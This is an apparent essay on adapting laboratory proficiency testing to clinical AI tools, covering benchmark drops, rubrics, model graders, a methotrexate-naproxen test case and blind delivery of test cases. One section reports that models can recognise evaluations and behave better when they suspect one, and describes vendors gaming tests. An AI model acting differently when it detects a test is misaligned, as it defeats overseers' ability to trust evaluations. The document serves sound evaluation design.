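For a language model, the matrix is everything in the chart except the few facts that decide the answer. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) varied only the matrix, giving 17 models the same multiple-choice questions in different settings. The questions covered 1,500 decisions from the records of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital. In one setting, the models received only the relevant facts. In another, they received the patient's whole record up to the day of the decision, which averaged 479 laboratory results and 25 notes. Every model scored lower with the whole record, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points.

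An operator could allow for an equal drop across all models, but the drops were unequal. Given just the facts, Gemma-4-26B scored 78.2 percent and GPT-5.4-mini scored 77.4. Given the whole record, they scored 60.7 and 64.9. A hospital that chose between them using cases that gave just the facts would have picked the one that did worse on real charts. The models were mostly small or fast versions. Today's strongest models would presumably lose less, but hospital products also run on cheaper ones.

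Changing only the format of exam questions can greatly lower a model's score. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". On the 68 questions that a clinician confirmed still worked, six models lost between 8.8 and 38.2 points. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lost least. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions altered in similar ways, and also made some questions open-ended. The best model lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

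Both teams interpret these drops in score as evidence that models rely on patterns in the answer options. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, and neither experiment shows how much doctors' scores would have dropped. Another of Lasik's results is easier to interpret because the questions did not change. When the team removed a sample answer from the instructions and restricted the form of the reply, one medical model's average on the unaltered exams rose from 16.8 to 55.8 percent.

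Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on three kinds of Chinese-language material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems scored 0.975 to 0.997 on questions about guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on short written scenarios, and 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory reports that did not state the clinical problem. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because many points depended on naming the supporting source, often a Chinese guideline, and the instructions never asked for one. The scoring less easily explains why the systems ranked differently on different material. OpenEvidence, a commercial medical tool, came seventh on the written scenarios and first on the real reports.

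*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks and reported scores of 84 to 90 percent on tests of knowledge and 45 to 69 percent on tests of practice. The tests differ in models, tasks and scales, so the gap does not measure a drop in any one system's performance, but it is in the same direction as the experimental results.

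An operator could copy the laboratory check. It would collect perhaps 30 real questions from hospitals' logs, have a panel agree on the answers, and run both these and the written cases through every product willing to take part. The written cases would be commutable enough to use if scores on them predicted scores on the real questions in the same way across products. With few products, the result would be imprecise. The rank correlation between Zhao's written scenarios and real reports was 0.19 across ten systems, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.73, which is too wide to show whether the two rankings agree. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) adds that no benchmark can settle some assumptions, such as whether a good answer leads to a good outcome for the patient.

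The most promising way to write a case is probably to alter a real chart, much as laboratories spike real serum. The operator removes whatever identifies the patient and changes the few entries needed to create the problem. This keeps the abbreviations, duplicated notes and irrelevant results that invented charts usually lack. A careless edit can create its own matrix effect, for instance when laboratory results show kidney failure but a note from the same morning calls kidney function normal. A pharmacist or doctor who did not write the case should read the whole chart for contradictions.

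### Settling the right answer

Clinical questions have no reference method to supply a target value, which leaves four imperfect substitutes.

A panel of experts is the most flexible source of reference answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged models' answers to short questions from a study collection for medical students. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84 percent of answers, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.612, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For most questions two physicians voted, and another voted when they split, which left only 2 percent of answers without a majority. Questions about real charts will divide a panel more often, since Zhao's physicians agreed least when they had to judge whether evidence applied to a particular patient.

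Panellists should also write their answers before they see any model's. Normand's clinician, who could see the model's output, agreed with it about whether a patient had a problem 95.7 percent of the time. From repeated runs, the team calculated that the model would have agreed with its own earlier verdicts only 87.8 percent of the time. The difference suggests that seeing the output influenced the clinician's judgement.

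Guidelines and reference books are cheaper, and anybody can check them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, a Mass General Brigham team had medical students score 21 models on 29 standard cases against the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference. But a guideline describes a typical patient. One of Normand's patients was a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease who had come off four kinds of heart drug nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting them all. The clinician marked this wrong, but it might well have been marked correct against an answer key copied from guidelines.

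What later happened to the patient is a good standard for judging a prediction, such as whether somebody would develop sepsis, but a poor one for judging advice. Most patients who get a slightly wrong dose come to no harm, and some who get the right dose still have complications such as bleeding. Records of what doctors did next are also a poor standard for advice. Normand and colleagues found that doctors changed medicines within three months for 30.8 percent of patients whose review had recorded a problem and 30.2 percent of those whose review had recorded none.

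Using the participants' consensus as the target value works in laboratory testing partly because instruments from different makers make different mistakes. It would be dangerous for clinical language models. If 30 of 40 hospitals run products built on the same foundation model, an error those products share becomes the target value, and a hospital that gets the right answer fails. Operators should use consensus only to find suspect cases, such as those where most products agree with each other but disagree with the panel.

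A sensible approach is for a panel of five or more to start from the guideline and record any reason for departing from it. When the panel disagrees, the operator can often score only the points that every member accepts. If three members would halve a dose and two would stop the drug, all five may still agree that the answer must mention the poor kidney function and recommend a repeat blood test. An AI scheme could also drop any criterion that fewer than 80 percent of the panel accept, which is the level of agreement laboratory programmes look for among their referees. The scheme should also accept a hospital's own written policy where that policy is safe. Otherwise, a hospital whose policy prefers ordinary heparin in kidney failure would lose points for following it.

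To handle guideline changes, Zhao and colleagues linked each medical claim in their scoring criteria to the supporting passage in a specific version of a document. When a guideline changes, a search finds every criterion that depends on it. They have not yet tried this on a real revision, but it seems easy to adopt. The operator should also set a guideline cutoff date for each round, so that a guideline published while answers are coming in does not cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

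### Scoring free text

A rubric breaks a good answer into separate criteria that a marker can judge yes or no. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives rules for writing them. A criterion should contain the real value, such as a creatinine of 0.9, and not just require a mention of creatinine. At least one criterion should test reasoning or a recommendation. If a wrong decision could be dangerous, one criterion should check that the answer does not give the dangerous advice. If a conclusion is debatable, the criterion should assess the reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. Zhao and colleagues add that no claim should earn points twice and that weights should reflect clinical importance. In their scheme, a single safety-critical error cancels all points for the item.

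The best-known rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Gong and colleagues describe it as 5,000 conversations with criteria developed by 262 physicians in 26 specialties. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, and 34 general ones apply to many. A PT scheme could use both kinds, because general criteria let an operator compare rounds that contain different cases. Like HealthBench, it could also use a set of physician verdicts to check automated graders. HealthBench's conversations are less useful because they are public and, according to *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), contain no clinical records.

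Two more recent benchmarks are closer to hospital work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases of clinicians' own queries, and PhysicianBench, in which models work inside a simulated health record. PhysicianBench has 100 cases and 670 checkpoints, some of which software can verify from the record afterwards. A case counts as a success only if every checkpoint passes, which is a good rule for a tool that places orders but a harsh one for a written answer.

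MedHELM, from a Stanford team, tests models on a range of clinical tasks, using a mix of exam questions and some health record data. A jury of several language models marks the answers. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that the jury's agreement with clinicians was only moderate, at 0.47, but higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other.

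Model graders are tempting because they could save most of the 333 hours that experts would spend reading each round's answers. On narrow, well-defined tasks they do well:

- *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1 percent agreement with physicians, and a kappa of 0.852, on replies to real patients' questions about surgery.
- In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Their kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician.
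- Philipp's best grader reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, where individual physicians averaged 0.709.
- Lasik's grader reached 0.649 against medical experts on open-ended exam answers.

Language models used as graders have biases that average agreement can hide. In Philipp's study, four of five models scored their own answers 8 to 16 points higher than unrelated models did. Physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, while seven of nine graders almost never declined. Pakull and colleagues tested six open models on German hospital documents. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed the graders' preference in 17 to 34 percent of cases, and all six favoured model-written text. When the team tested replacing the experts with a grader, it missed 10.2 percent of clinical errors. Zhao and colleagues found that graders also favour longer text, with an extra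 1,000 characters raising a score by about 0.058 on their scale.

The choice of grader also affects the score. *MeditronFO* (2026) regraded one model's HealthBench answers with a different grader. The score rose by 6.9 points on the full set and 11.6 on the hard cases, but fell by 6.4 on the general criteria, so no single correction could make the two graders' scores comparable. If an operator upgraded its grader between March and July, all 40 hospitals might seem to improve because of the upgrade alone.

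A scheme could therefore let software mark plain facts, provided that two unrelated graders mark every answer and a person resolves any disagreements. Neither grader should come from the same family as any model under test. Each grader's version should stay fixed across rounds, or the operator should regrade old answers whenever it changes. A clinician should also check every answer for critical errors, which at two minutes each takes about 67 hours a round, a fifth of the original time.

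### A complete case for the medication tool

The clinical details below are illustrative, and pharmacists and rheumatologists would have to approve them before any hospital used them.

The patient is a 71-year-old woman who weighs 62 kilograms and has rheumatoid arthritis. It is Friday. Her medicines list shows a blood pressure tablet, a statin and methotrexate, 15 milligrams once a week on Mondays, which her rheumatologist has prescribed for six years. The rheumatologist's last letter says she should also take folic acid, but the list omits it. Eight days ago an urgent care clinic gave her naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a sore knee. The naproxen is recorded only in the clinic's scanned note. Her creatinine was 0.9 milligrams per decilitre three months ago and is 1.5 this morning. She has had no blood count in those three months. The chart also contains about 60 documents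 that are irrelevant to the question.

The clinician types that the knee still hurts and asks whether the patient can have another two weeks of naproxen. The question does not mention methotrexate or the kidneys, so the tool has to find the problem itself.

The reference answer is no. She should stop naproxen today. Her estimated creatinine clearance has fallen from about 56 to 34 millilitres per minute, naproxen may be the cause, and methotrexate builds up to toxic levels when the kidneys are failing. She needs a blood count now, and somebody should speak to rheumatology before Monday's dose. Somebody should also address the missing folic acid, and acetaminophen is a safer choice for her knee.

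| Criterion, yes or no | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises stopping naproxen now | 3 |
| Gives the rise in creatinine from 0.9 to 1.5 | 2 |
| Links poorer kidney function to a build-up of methotrexate | 2 |
| Advises contacting rheumatology before Monday's dose | 3 |
| Advises a blood count now | 2 |
| Notices that folic acid is missing from the list | 1 |
| Suggests a painkiller that is not an anti-inflammatory | 1 |

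Under the critical-error rule, an answer scores zero for the whole case if it allows naproxen to continue, replaces it with another anti-inflammatory tablet, or describes methotrexate as a daily drug. Patients have died after taking weekly methotrexate every day by mistake. An answer that meets all seven criteria but gives the dose as "15 mg daily" scores 0 out of 14.

If the panel agreed on calling rheumatology but split on whether to cancel Monday's dose first, the rubric scores only the call. An answer that stops naproxen, gives the creatinine values and explains the danger, but tells the clinician to end methotrexate permanently without consulting anyone, earns 7 points. Stopping methotrexate could bring the patient's arthritis back, which is bad for her but not usually dangerous, so the answer loses points for this error but not its whole score for the case. Normand's model made a similar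 mistake with a patient on methotrexate and an anti-inflammatory.

The operator should also write a twin case in which the same woman has a steady creatinine of 0.9, takes folic acid, and has a letter from her rheumatologist approving naproxen with regular blood tests. Her latest tests are normal. The right answer is now yes, with continued blood tests. A tool that rejects every painkiller would pass the original case but fail this one.

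At Hospital B, the tool could not find this morning's creatinine and would probably miss the danger, however good the model's judgement.

### Piloting, leaks and the price of fresh cases

Even official questions contain many faults. Lasik and colleagues' experts marked the question as invalid in 167 of 1,200 assessments, because it was poor or out of date. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) lists faults that other researchers found in MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, including wrong answer keys and questions that refer to a missing picture. In a pilot, clinicians who did not write the case should answer it from the chart alone. If good clinicians miss the intended answer, the fault may lie in the case. The operator should also run the case through a few products. A case that every product passes does little to distinguish them, but it is worth including occasionally,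 because a sudden failure on an easy case strongly suggests that an update has broken something.

Written test cases, unlike serum samples, can become easier after they have been used. Once a case or its answer has appeared online, a model may be trained on it and repeat the answer from memory. Cases can also leak more directly through the PT scheme, because each one passes through the vendor's servers, and usually the foundation-model company's, the first time it is used. The contract should forbid both companies from keeping test cases or training on them, but a hospital cannot easily verify that they comply.

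Detecting a leak afterwards is difficult. Lasik and colleagues estimated how much of the Polish exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026 six models had already seen. The estimates were fairly low, but they did not fall for the 2026 questions, which the models had had the least chance to see, so the check may measure something other than exposure. Wu and colleagues found little sign of leakage for most of their clinical texts, but an operator cannot rely on that result once a new model comes out.

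The safest approach is to use each case in only one round. The operator can then publish it with its rubric so that hospitals can learn from their mistakes. Within a round, changing the patient's name, age, weight and laboratory values for each hospital makes copying harder, though each change means recalculating the reference answer. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper source of cases with MedEvalArena, a benchmark that its makers can regenerate at any time using six leading models. Clinicians would still need to check model-written cases, which may share blind spots with the products they test.

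New cases are expensive to write. Suppose an author takes three hours to write one, five panellists spend half an hour each on it, checking the sources takes an hour and piloting takes an hour and a half, for a total of eight hours. Three rounds of 50 cases would then take 1,200 hours of skilled time a year, or 30 hours for each of the 40 hospitals. These figures are guesses, but writing the cases would probably cost as much as having experts read all the answers. Using twins and altered copies of the same chart would lower the cost. If a scheme saved money by reusing its cases, after a few rounds it would mainly be testing whether the models had seen them before.

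## Delivering cases so that they pass for routine work

Once the panel has approved the naproxen case, the scheme operator has to get it into the medication tool at 40 hospitals. Most laboratory PT offers no model for disguising the case, because it is open, or declared, and the staff know which tubes are the test, as they do with the potassium samples. In a blind test, the tube arrives under a patient's name with an ordinary request, and the staff who handle it cannot tell it from routine work.

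*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes two familiar weaknesses of open tests for veterinary laboratories. A laboratory may report the average of several measurements, which hides the scatter in its results. People also change how they work when they know they are being assessed (the Hawthorne effect). According to anecdotes, some laboratories stop all other work and recalibrate their instruments when proficiency testing samples arrive.

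### What blind samples have revealed

Blood lead testing provides the clearest comparison between disguised and open samples. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, took blood from up to 72 pools, disguised it as routine patient specimens and sent it to up to 42 certified laboratories. The laboratories also received portions of the same pools openly, from their usual proficiency testing provider. Under the CLIA limits for lead, a result had to be within 4 micrograms per decilitre of the target or within 10 percent, whichever was greater. Laboratories missed these limits on 4.5 percent of the open samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

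In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories had a statistically significant difference between their open and blind results. Seven passed the open test but scored below the passing mark of 80 percent on the blind samples. Parsons and colleagues still judged most of the differences too small to matter clinically, and suggested occasional blind testing as a deterrent. That seems generous, since about a third of the laboratories would have failed the blind test. But extra care with open samples may not explain the whole gap, because blind samples also go through the same registration and labelling as patients' samples, where mistakes can happen.

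In an earlier study of drug testing, reported by Hansen, Caudill and Boone in 1985, the Centers for Disease Control sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through methadone clinics, as if they came from patients. Error rates varied widely between laboratories, and the researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew were tests. US federal agencies that test their employees for drugs must now mix blind samples in with the real ones, at a rate of at least 3 percent.

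Since 2015, the quality division of the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has slipped invented cases into the ordinary workload. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the work needed to disguise them. Staff take a name and date of birth from a fake-name website, pick a street address from an online map and generate a case number in the police department's records system. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names, and the division tells the officer each time in case an analyst calls with a question.

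By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 test cases. Analysts had finished 901 of them and recognised 51, or about 6 percent, as tests. They recognised some forms because the handwriting was too neat, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would grip it. One examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The centre gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess, so that analysts report their suspicions and the division can make later tests harder to spot.

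Analysts completed all 901 disguised cases satisfactorily, but the cases also tested the steps around the analysis. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on the packaging, and the centre added a third check. An open test sent straight to the analyst's bench would probably not have revealed this mistake.

Blind cases can also show how often people decline to give an answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of Houston's invented firearms cases. Examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly excluded a pair of bullets or cartridge cases, but they called 31 percent of the true matches inconclusive, and 74 percent of the pairs that came from different guns. The centre accepts "inconclusive" as a sound answer when the evidence is poor, and it had made some of the evidence poor on purpose. Open tests reveal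 little about how often examiners answer this way, because the agreed answer is usually a match or an exclusion. It would take a similar blind test to show that a medication tool told doctors to "consult a pharmacist" in a third of ordinary cases.

The Houston programme is run from inside the laboratory. An outside body could not have obtained the case numbers, the officers' names or the confiscated drugs by itself, and a scheme for hospitals will have the same difficulty.

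### The ban on asking another laboratory

Because laboratories usually know which samples are for proficiency testing (PT), the law has to discourage cheating. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *White Lake Family Medicine, P.C.* (2004) quotes the 1988 House of Representatives report on CLIA. The committee had heard that some laboratories ran repeated tests on PT samples, gave them to better-qualified staff than usual or sent them to another laboratory. It wrote that such practices "obviously undermine the purpose of proficiency testing". The ban on PT referral addresses sending samples to another laboratory, and the rule that staff must treat PT samples like patients' samples addresses the other two practices.

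CMS enforced the ban strictly against Wade Pediatrics, a small practice in Oklahoma (Gorsuch, 2009, *Wade Pediatrics v. Department of Health and Human Services*). Its laboratory failed parts of two proficiency tests in 2005, and a CMS investigator suggested training and equipment comparisons with another certified laboratory, such as the one at a nearby hospital in Muskogee. When the next samples came in February 2006, a technician drove them to Muskogee, tested them on the hospital's equipment, brought them back and tested them again at Wade. The laboratory did the same in May, and CMS revoked its certificate for a year.

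Wade argued that it had reported its own results and had used Muskogee's only to check them. The federal appeals court compared this to a student who checks his answers by looking over a classmate's shoulder. Wade also said it had meant to improve its work, not to break the law, but the court held that deliberately taking the samples to Muskogee was enough. Wade blamed CMS for recommending the collaboration, but the court replied that CMS had recommended training and comparing equipment and had never suggested sharing PT samples during a test.

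Losing the certificate also ends Medicare payment. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a brochure for laboratories, warns that for two years the owner may lose the right to own or operate any laboratory, and the director may lose the right to direct one. CMS can also impose fines. In the Departmental Appeals Board's *Medicos Para La Familia* (2019), a judge upheld the revocation of a Tennessee laboratory's certificate. CMS had also fined the laboratory $75,000, or $3,000 for each of 25 referrals.

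Until Congress changed the law at the end of 2012, CMS had to revoke a laboratory's certificate for any intentional referral of PT samples. That summer, according to The Dark Report (2012), a trade newsletter, CMS told Ohio State University's medical centre that it would lose its licence in August unless it appealed. The centre had itself reported that staff had referred PT samples inadvertently. CMS now sorts referrals into three categories and keeps the heaviest penalties for repeat offenders and for laboratories that report another's results as their own, according to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition* on enrolment and testing, a first mistake can bring a lesser sanction if the laboratory was following its normal written procedure for confirming patients' results.

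Records revealed the offences in several of these cases. White Lake, a doctors' practice in Michigan, wrote its own measurements in its logbook but reported different ones for 47 of 50 samples. Those 47 results were identical to the ones from another practice where the same analyst worked. The instrument used for the Tennessee laboratory's results printed its owner's name on each one, and the owner was a sister laboratory upstairs. In the Departmental Appeals Board's *Laboratorio Concordia Lugaro* (2021), a Puerto Rican laboratory had reported results for samples it never received because it had not paid the PT programme's bill.

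### How a language model could get special treatment

Each of the practices that worried Congress would be easy to reproduce in software. The vendor of the medication tool could put a test question to its model ten times and return the most common answer. It could send the question to a larger and more expensive model than the one doctors normally get, or hold the reply for a few minutes while a pharmacist corrects it. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, admitting in 2015 that their software recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then.

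A vendor could easily spot the test questions if the operator were careless. Fifty questions might arrive in one afternoon from an account that had never asked anything before, about patients with no appointments. The same 71-year-old woman with a sore knee might turn up at 40 hospitals in one week. The scheme's account could also get special treatment without anyone intending to cheat, for example if an engineer put it on a list of important customers who get the newest model first.

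The ban on PT referral cannot be copied directly into an AI scheme, because the tool sends questions from the hospital to other companies' servers every day, and the ban would rule out the tool itself. The better rule is that a test question must take the same route as the same question from a doctor. If the tool normally passes hard questions to a larger model, it should do so in the test. If a pharmacist normally approves each dose before the doctor sees it, the pharmacist may approve the test doses too. The vendor may not add a step because the question is a test. Laboratories have a similar rule against extra measurements, which CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs* also applies to second instruments.

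Hospitals can also bias the result. At Hospital B, where the tool cannot see recent laboratory results, the IT department might connect them for the test account but not for the doctors' accounts. A pharmacist trying to help might rewrite the question to ask whether a patient on methotrexate whose creatinine has risen to 1.5 can have more naproxen, which already contains most of the answer. Participating hospitals should enter the operator's wording exactly and should not discuss answers with each other until the round closes.

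The model itself may also recognise the test. Since 2025, AI companies and outside testers have repeatedly reported that leading models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Some models mention this in their written reasoning, and in some safety tests they behaved better when they suspected an evaluation. Most of this work concerns safety tests, so it does not show how much recognition would raise a score on medication questions. The effect could be small, since recognising a test does not supply missing medical knowledge. But the naproxen case depends on the tool looking for a danger that the doctor did not mention, and a model that suspects a test may search the chart harder than it would for a real patient.

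### Four ways to deliver a case

The cheapest route is for the operator to send the chart and question directly to the product through the vendor's API. Hospitals don't need to do anything, and an invented chart puts no real patient's privacy at risk. The vendor's terms may forbid systematic testing, so the operator needs permission, which usually comes with an account that identifies the operator to the vendor. The main problem is that the case bypasses the hospital's connections and policies. The creatinine result missing at Hospital B would be typed into the chart, and the test would measure the vendor's product instead of the configuration that doctors use.

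A test account at the hospital is closer to routine use. A staff member opens an invented patient's record in a test copy of the records system and asks the tool the operator's question. Nobody can mistake the patient for a real one, so there is little danger. But the test copy may lag behind the live system, lack some of its data feeds or connect to a separate test version of the vendor's product. It may also contain copies of real patients' records, which the operator should not have access to. A special login to the live product avoids most of these differences if it has the same permissions and connections as a doctor's.

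The third route puts an invented patient into the live record. The tool then reads her chart through the same connections it uses for real patients, and the question can come from an ordinary clinician's account. This is the nearest equivalent to Houston's method, and the most dangerous, because hospital computers use the record to send reminders, reserve beds, bill insurers, share records with other hospitals and report certain infections to the authorities. A nurse might waste time looking for the patient. Worse, somebody might enter a real patient's results under the invented name. Billing Medicare for her treatment could count as a false claim, and an invented note under a real doctor's name raises questions about falsified records that the hospital's lawyers would have to settle first.

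Houston found ways to contain similar risks. It entered volunteers' fingerprints under false names in the local police database only, and used only types of crime for which examiners do not search the state and national databases. Its DNA section checks unknown profiles against an internal list, which keeps the staff's DNA out of the national database. A hospital could similarly keep a list of invented patients that its billing, reporting and ordering systems check before acting. The tool must not have access to the list. Many hospitals already keep a few fictitious patients for checking software, but often give them surnames like "Test" or "ZZZ", which prevent confusion among staff but also reveal to a language model that the case is a test.

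Staff marked test bullets for Houston's firearms section with an ultraviolet pen, so that managers could identify them afterwards but examiners could not see the marks. A hospital can do the same for an invented chart by giving it an ordinary-looking record number and keeping that number on a private list. The patient should be an outpatient without appointments or active orders, so that no ward expects her. The hospital should remove her record once the round closes, and one named person should be on call until it is removed.

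The fourth route is to replay a past case. The hospital takes a question that a doctor once asked, restores the chart to its state at that moment and puts the question to the tool again. This is the most realistic route, and nobody has to invent the untidiness of a real case. In the United States, federal privacy rules let a hospital use its own records to check the quality of its care without asking each patient for permission. An outside operator would need either a contract binding it to the same rules or records with the identifying details removed.

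If the tool searches today's chart when a past case is replayed, it may find the bleeding that followed the wrong dose, or the letter in which a specialist corrected it, and so answer with hindsight. The hospital therefore needs a copy of the chart as it stood at the time of the original case, which many records systems do not easily provide. Each hospital would also replay different patients, so their scores would not be comparable. A replay might reveal that a real patient received dangerous advice, so the hospital should decide beforehand who will follow it up.

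These routes differ in who is likely to recognise a test:

| Route | Hospital staff | Vendor | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's interface | Take no part | Yes, from the account | Likely, if the chart is tidy or incomplete |
| Test account at the hospital | Yes | Probably, from the account or a burst of questions | Likely, if the patient looks artificial |
| Invented patient in the live record | Only those who place her | Unlikely, if the cases vary and arrive slowly | Possible, from flaws in the chart |
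| Replayed real case | Only those who run the replay | Possible, if it kept the original question | Least likely |

Tools that listen to consultations need a different method because their input is a conversation. Researchers studying doctors have sometimes sent trained actors into clinics as patients, with the clinic's agreement but without telling the doctor which visit was the test. An actor could test a note-drafting tool in the same way, but each case would cost much more.

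### Making special treatment hard to hide

The operator should choose when to release each test case, and the hospital should enter it within the hour. If a hospital's clinicians ask the tool 200 questions a day, 50 test cases in one day would stand out. Spread over four working weeks, they would make up about 1 percent of the questions, well below the 5 percent of casework that Houston aims for. With slow delivery, however, the hospitals that receive a case first could warn the others, and the vendor may update the product before the round ends. Using copies of each case with different names and numbers makes such warnings less useful.

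The hospital should log every test answer with the version identifier it already requires from its vendor, the time the answer took, and the number of times the product consulted a model. The operator should take the answers directly from this log, not from a form filled in afterwards. White Lake's analyst could report false numbers because a person transferred the results from the logbook to the PT programme.

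A dishonest vendor could print the usual version number on an answer from a better model. To catch this, the hospital can compare the test answers with answers to similar questions that doctors asked in the same weeks. For each test case about kidney function and dosing, for example, it would pull a routine question on the same subject. If test answers take 40 seconds and routine ones take 8, or if test answers consistently have twice as many words, the hospital should ask the vendor why. These checks need little expert time, and the hospital can run them without sending patients' data anywhere.

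Comparing the quality of the answers is a stronger check but requires many more answers. An operator could send some cases openly and disguise others, as Parsons and colleagues did with lead and as Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, did with urine at 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. If 4.5 percent of open answers and 17.7 percent of disguised ones were wrong, as in the lead study, then by a standard calculation a single hospital would need about 85 answers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, which is more than a whole round. But three disguised cases at each of the 40 hospitals would produce 120 answers, enough to detect a gap of that size in the vendor's product, if the cases are varied and otherwise as difficult as the open ones. A hospital that gave its own test account special treatment could still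 escape notice.

The operator can also measure how well its disguises work. Before a round, a hospital could mix 30 test cases with 30 real questions on its own secure system and ask a language model, preferably the one the product runs on, to pick out the tests. A model that guesses would be right about half the time. If it is right on 50 of the 60, the disguise has failed, and the reasons it gives may help to improve the cases, much as Houston's gift cards did. A result near half is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may pick up a cue that it does not report when asked.

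A new scheme could not deliver tests that nobody recognises to every hospital in every round. That would need an insider at each site, changes to billing and reporting systems, and a steady supply of convincing charts. Houston's experience suggests that a programme in one organisation would need at least two full-time staff, and Houston's invented cases did not have to pass as real when read by a language model that can process a whole chart in seconds.

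A first scheme could reasonably deliver most cases openly, with the hospital knowing which questions were tests, through a login to the live product with a doctor's ordinary permissions. The vendor would agree in its contract to unannounced testing and would know that a round was due, but not when the cases would arrive or which they were. At hospitals that can do it safely, the quality office would add the three disguised cases, and only that office and the few clinicians who lend their accounts would know about them. A hospital that cannot keep an invented patient out of its billing system should use only the open cases until it can. A scheme with fewer than 40 hospitals running disguised cases will need more of them at each.

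## Scoring answers against a target and against peers

When the round closes, the scheme operator has to turn several thousand marked answers into something a hospital can act on. A laboratory programme checks whether each result is close enough to the right value and whether it matches what other laboratories got with the same method. A laboratory with a spoiled reagent will usually fail both checks. But if a manufacturer ships every customer a faulty calibrator, the material of known value that sets an analyser's scale, the laboratories will all agree on wrong results.

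### Targets, limits and z-scores

Target values in laboratory proficiency testing are not fully independent of the laboratories. *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a guide in the laboratory trade magazine MLO, reports that the original plan under CLIA was for reference methods to supply the targets, but this proved impossible. Programmes mostly use the average of the participants' results, excluding outliers, or the findings of at least ten referee laboratories.

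Each target has an acceptance limit around it. Under the eCFR, a glucose result may be off by 8 percent or 6 milligrams per decilitre, and a creatinine result by 10 percent or 0.2 milligrams per decilitre, whichever is larger in each case. If the woman in the naproxen case has a true creatinine of 1.5, one laboratory could report 1.3 and another 1.7, and both would pass. Her estimated kidney function would be 39 by the first result and just under 30 by the second, and the American label for enoxaparin gives a lower dose below 30.

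Miller, Jones and colleagues (2011) explain in *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* that regulators set wide limits because they want to find laboratories so poor that they should stop testing. Passing therefore does not mean that a laboratory meets every clinical need. Other schemes set statistical limits from the spread of participants' results, or clinical limits from the size of error that could change a decision about a patient. Miller and colleagues consider clinical limits desirable but report that they have been hard to put into practice.

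Another common measure is the z-score in ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the formula:

z = (result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for proficiency assessment

The assigned value is the target, and the standard deviation is the scatter that the scheme treats as normal. According to Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, a z-score between −2 and 2 is usually considered satisfactory, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction requires action. If a scheme sets the standard deviation for potassium at 0.15, a result of 4.6 against a target of 4.2 has a z-score of 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7. This result is a warning under ISO 13528 and unacceptable under CLIA.

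If a laboratory's errors follow a bell curve and are no larger than the scheme expects, about 4.6 percent of its results will fall beyond the line at 2 by chance, and about 0.3 percent beyond the line at 3. The choice of standard deviation matters a great deal, since halving it doubles every score. Miller and colleagues point out that when schemes calculate it from each peer group's own results, users of an erratic method get generous limits and little reason to switch to a better one, while users of a very precise method can fail with results that are good enough for patients.

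### What five samples can show

A laboratory passes a CLIA round if at least four of its five results are acceptable. If each result independently has an 80 percent chance of being acceptable, the chance that all five are acceptable is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.41, because any one of the five could be the miss. So the laboratory has a 0.74 probability of passing and a 0.26 probability of failing.

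CMS steps in after two failures in a row or two in three rounds. The chance that this laboratory fails two or more of its first three rounds is 3 × 0.26² × 0.74 + 0.26³, or 0.17. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Share of results that are acceptable | Chance of passing one round | Chance of failing two or more of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.17 |
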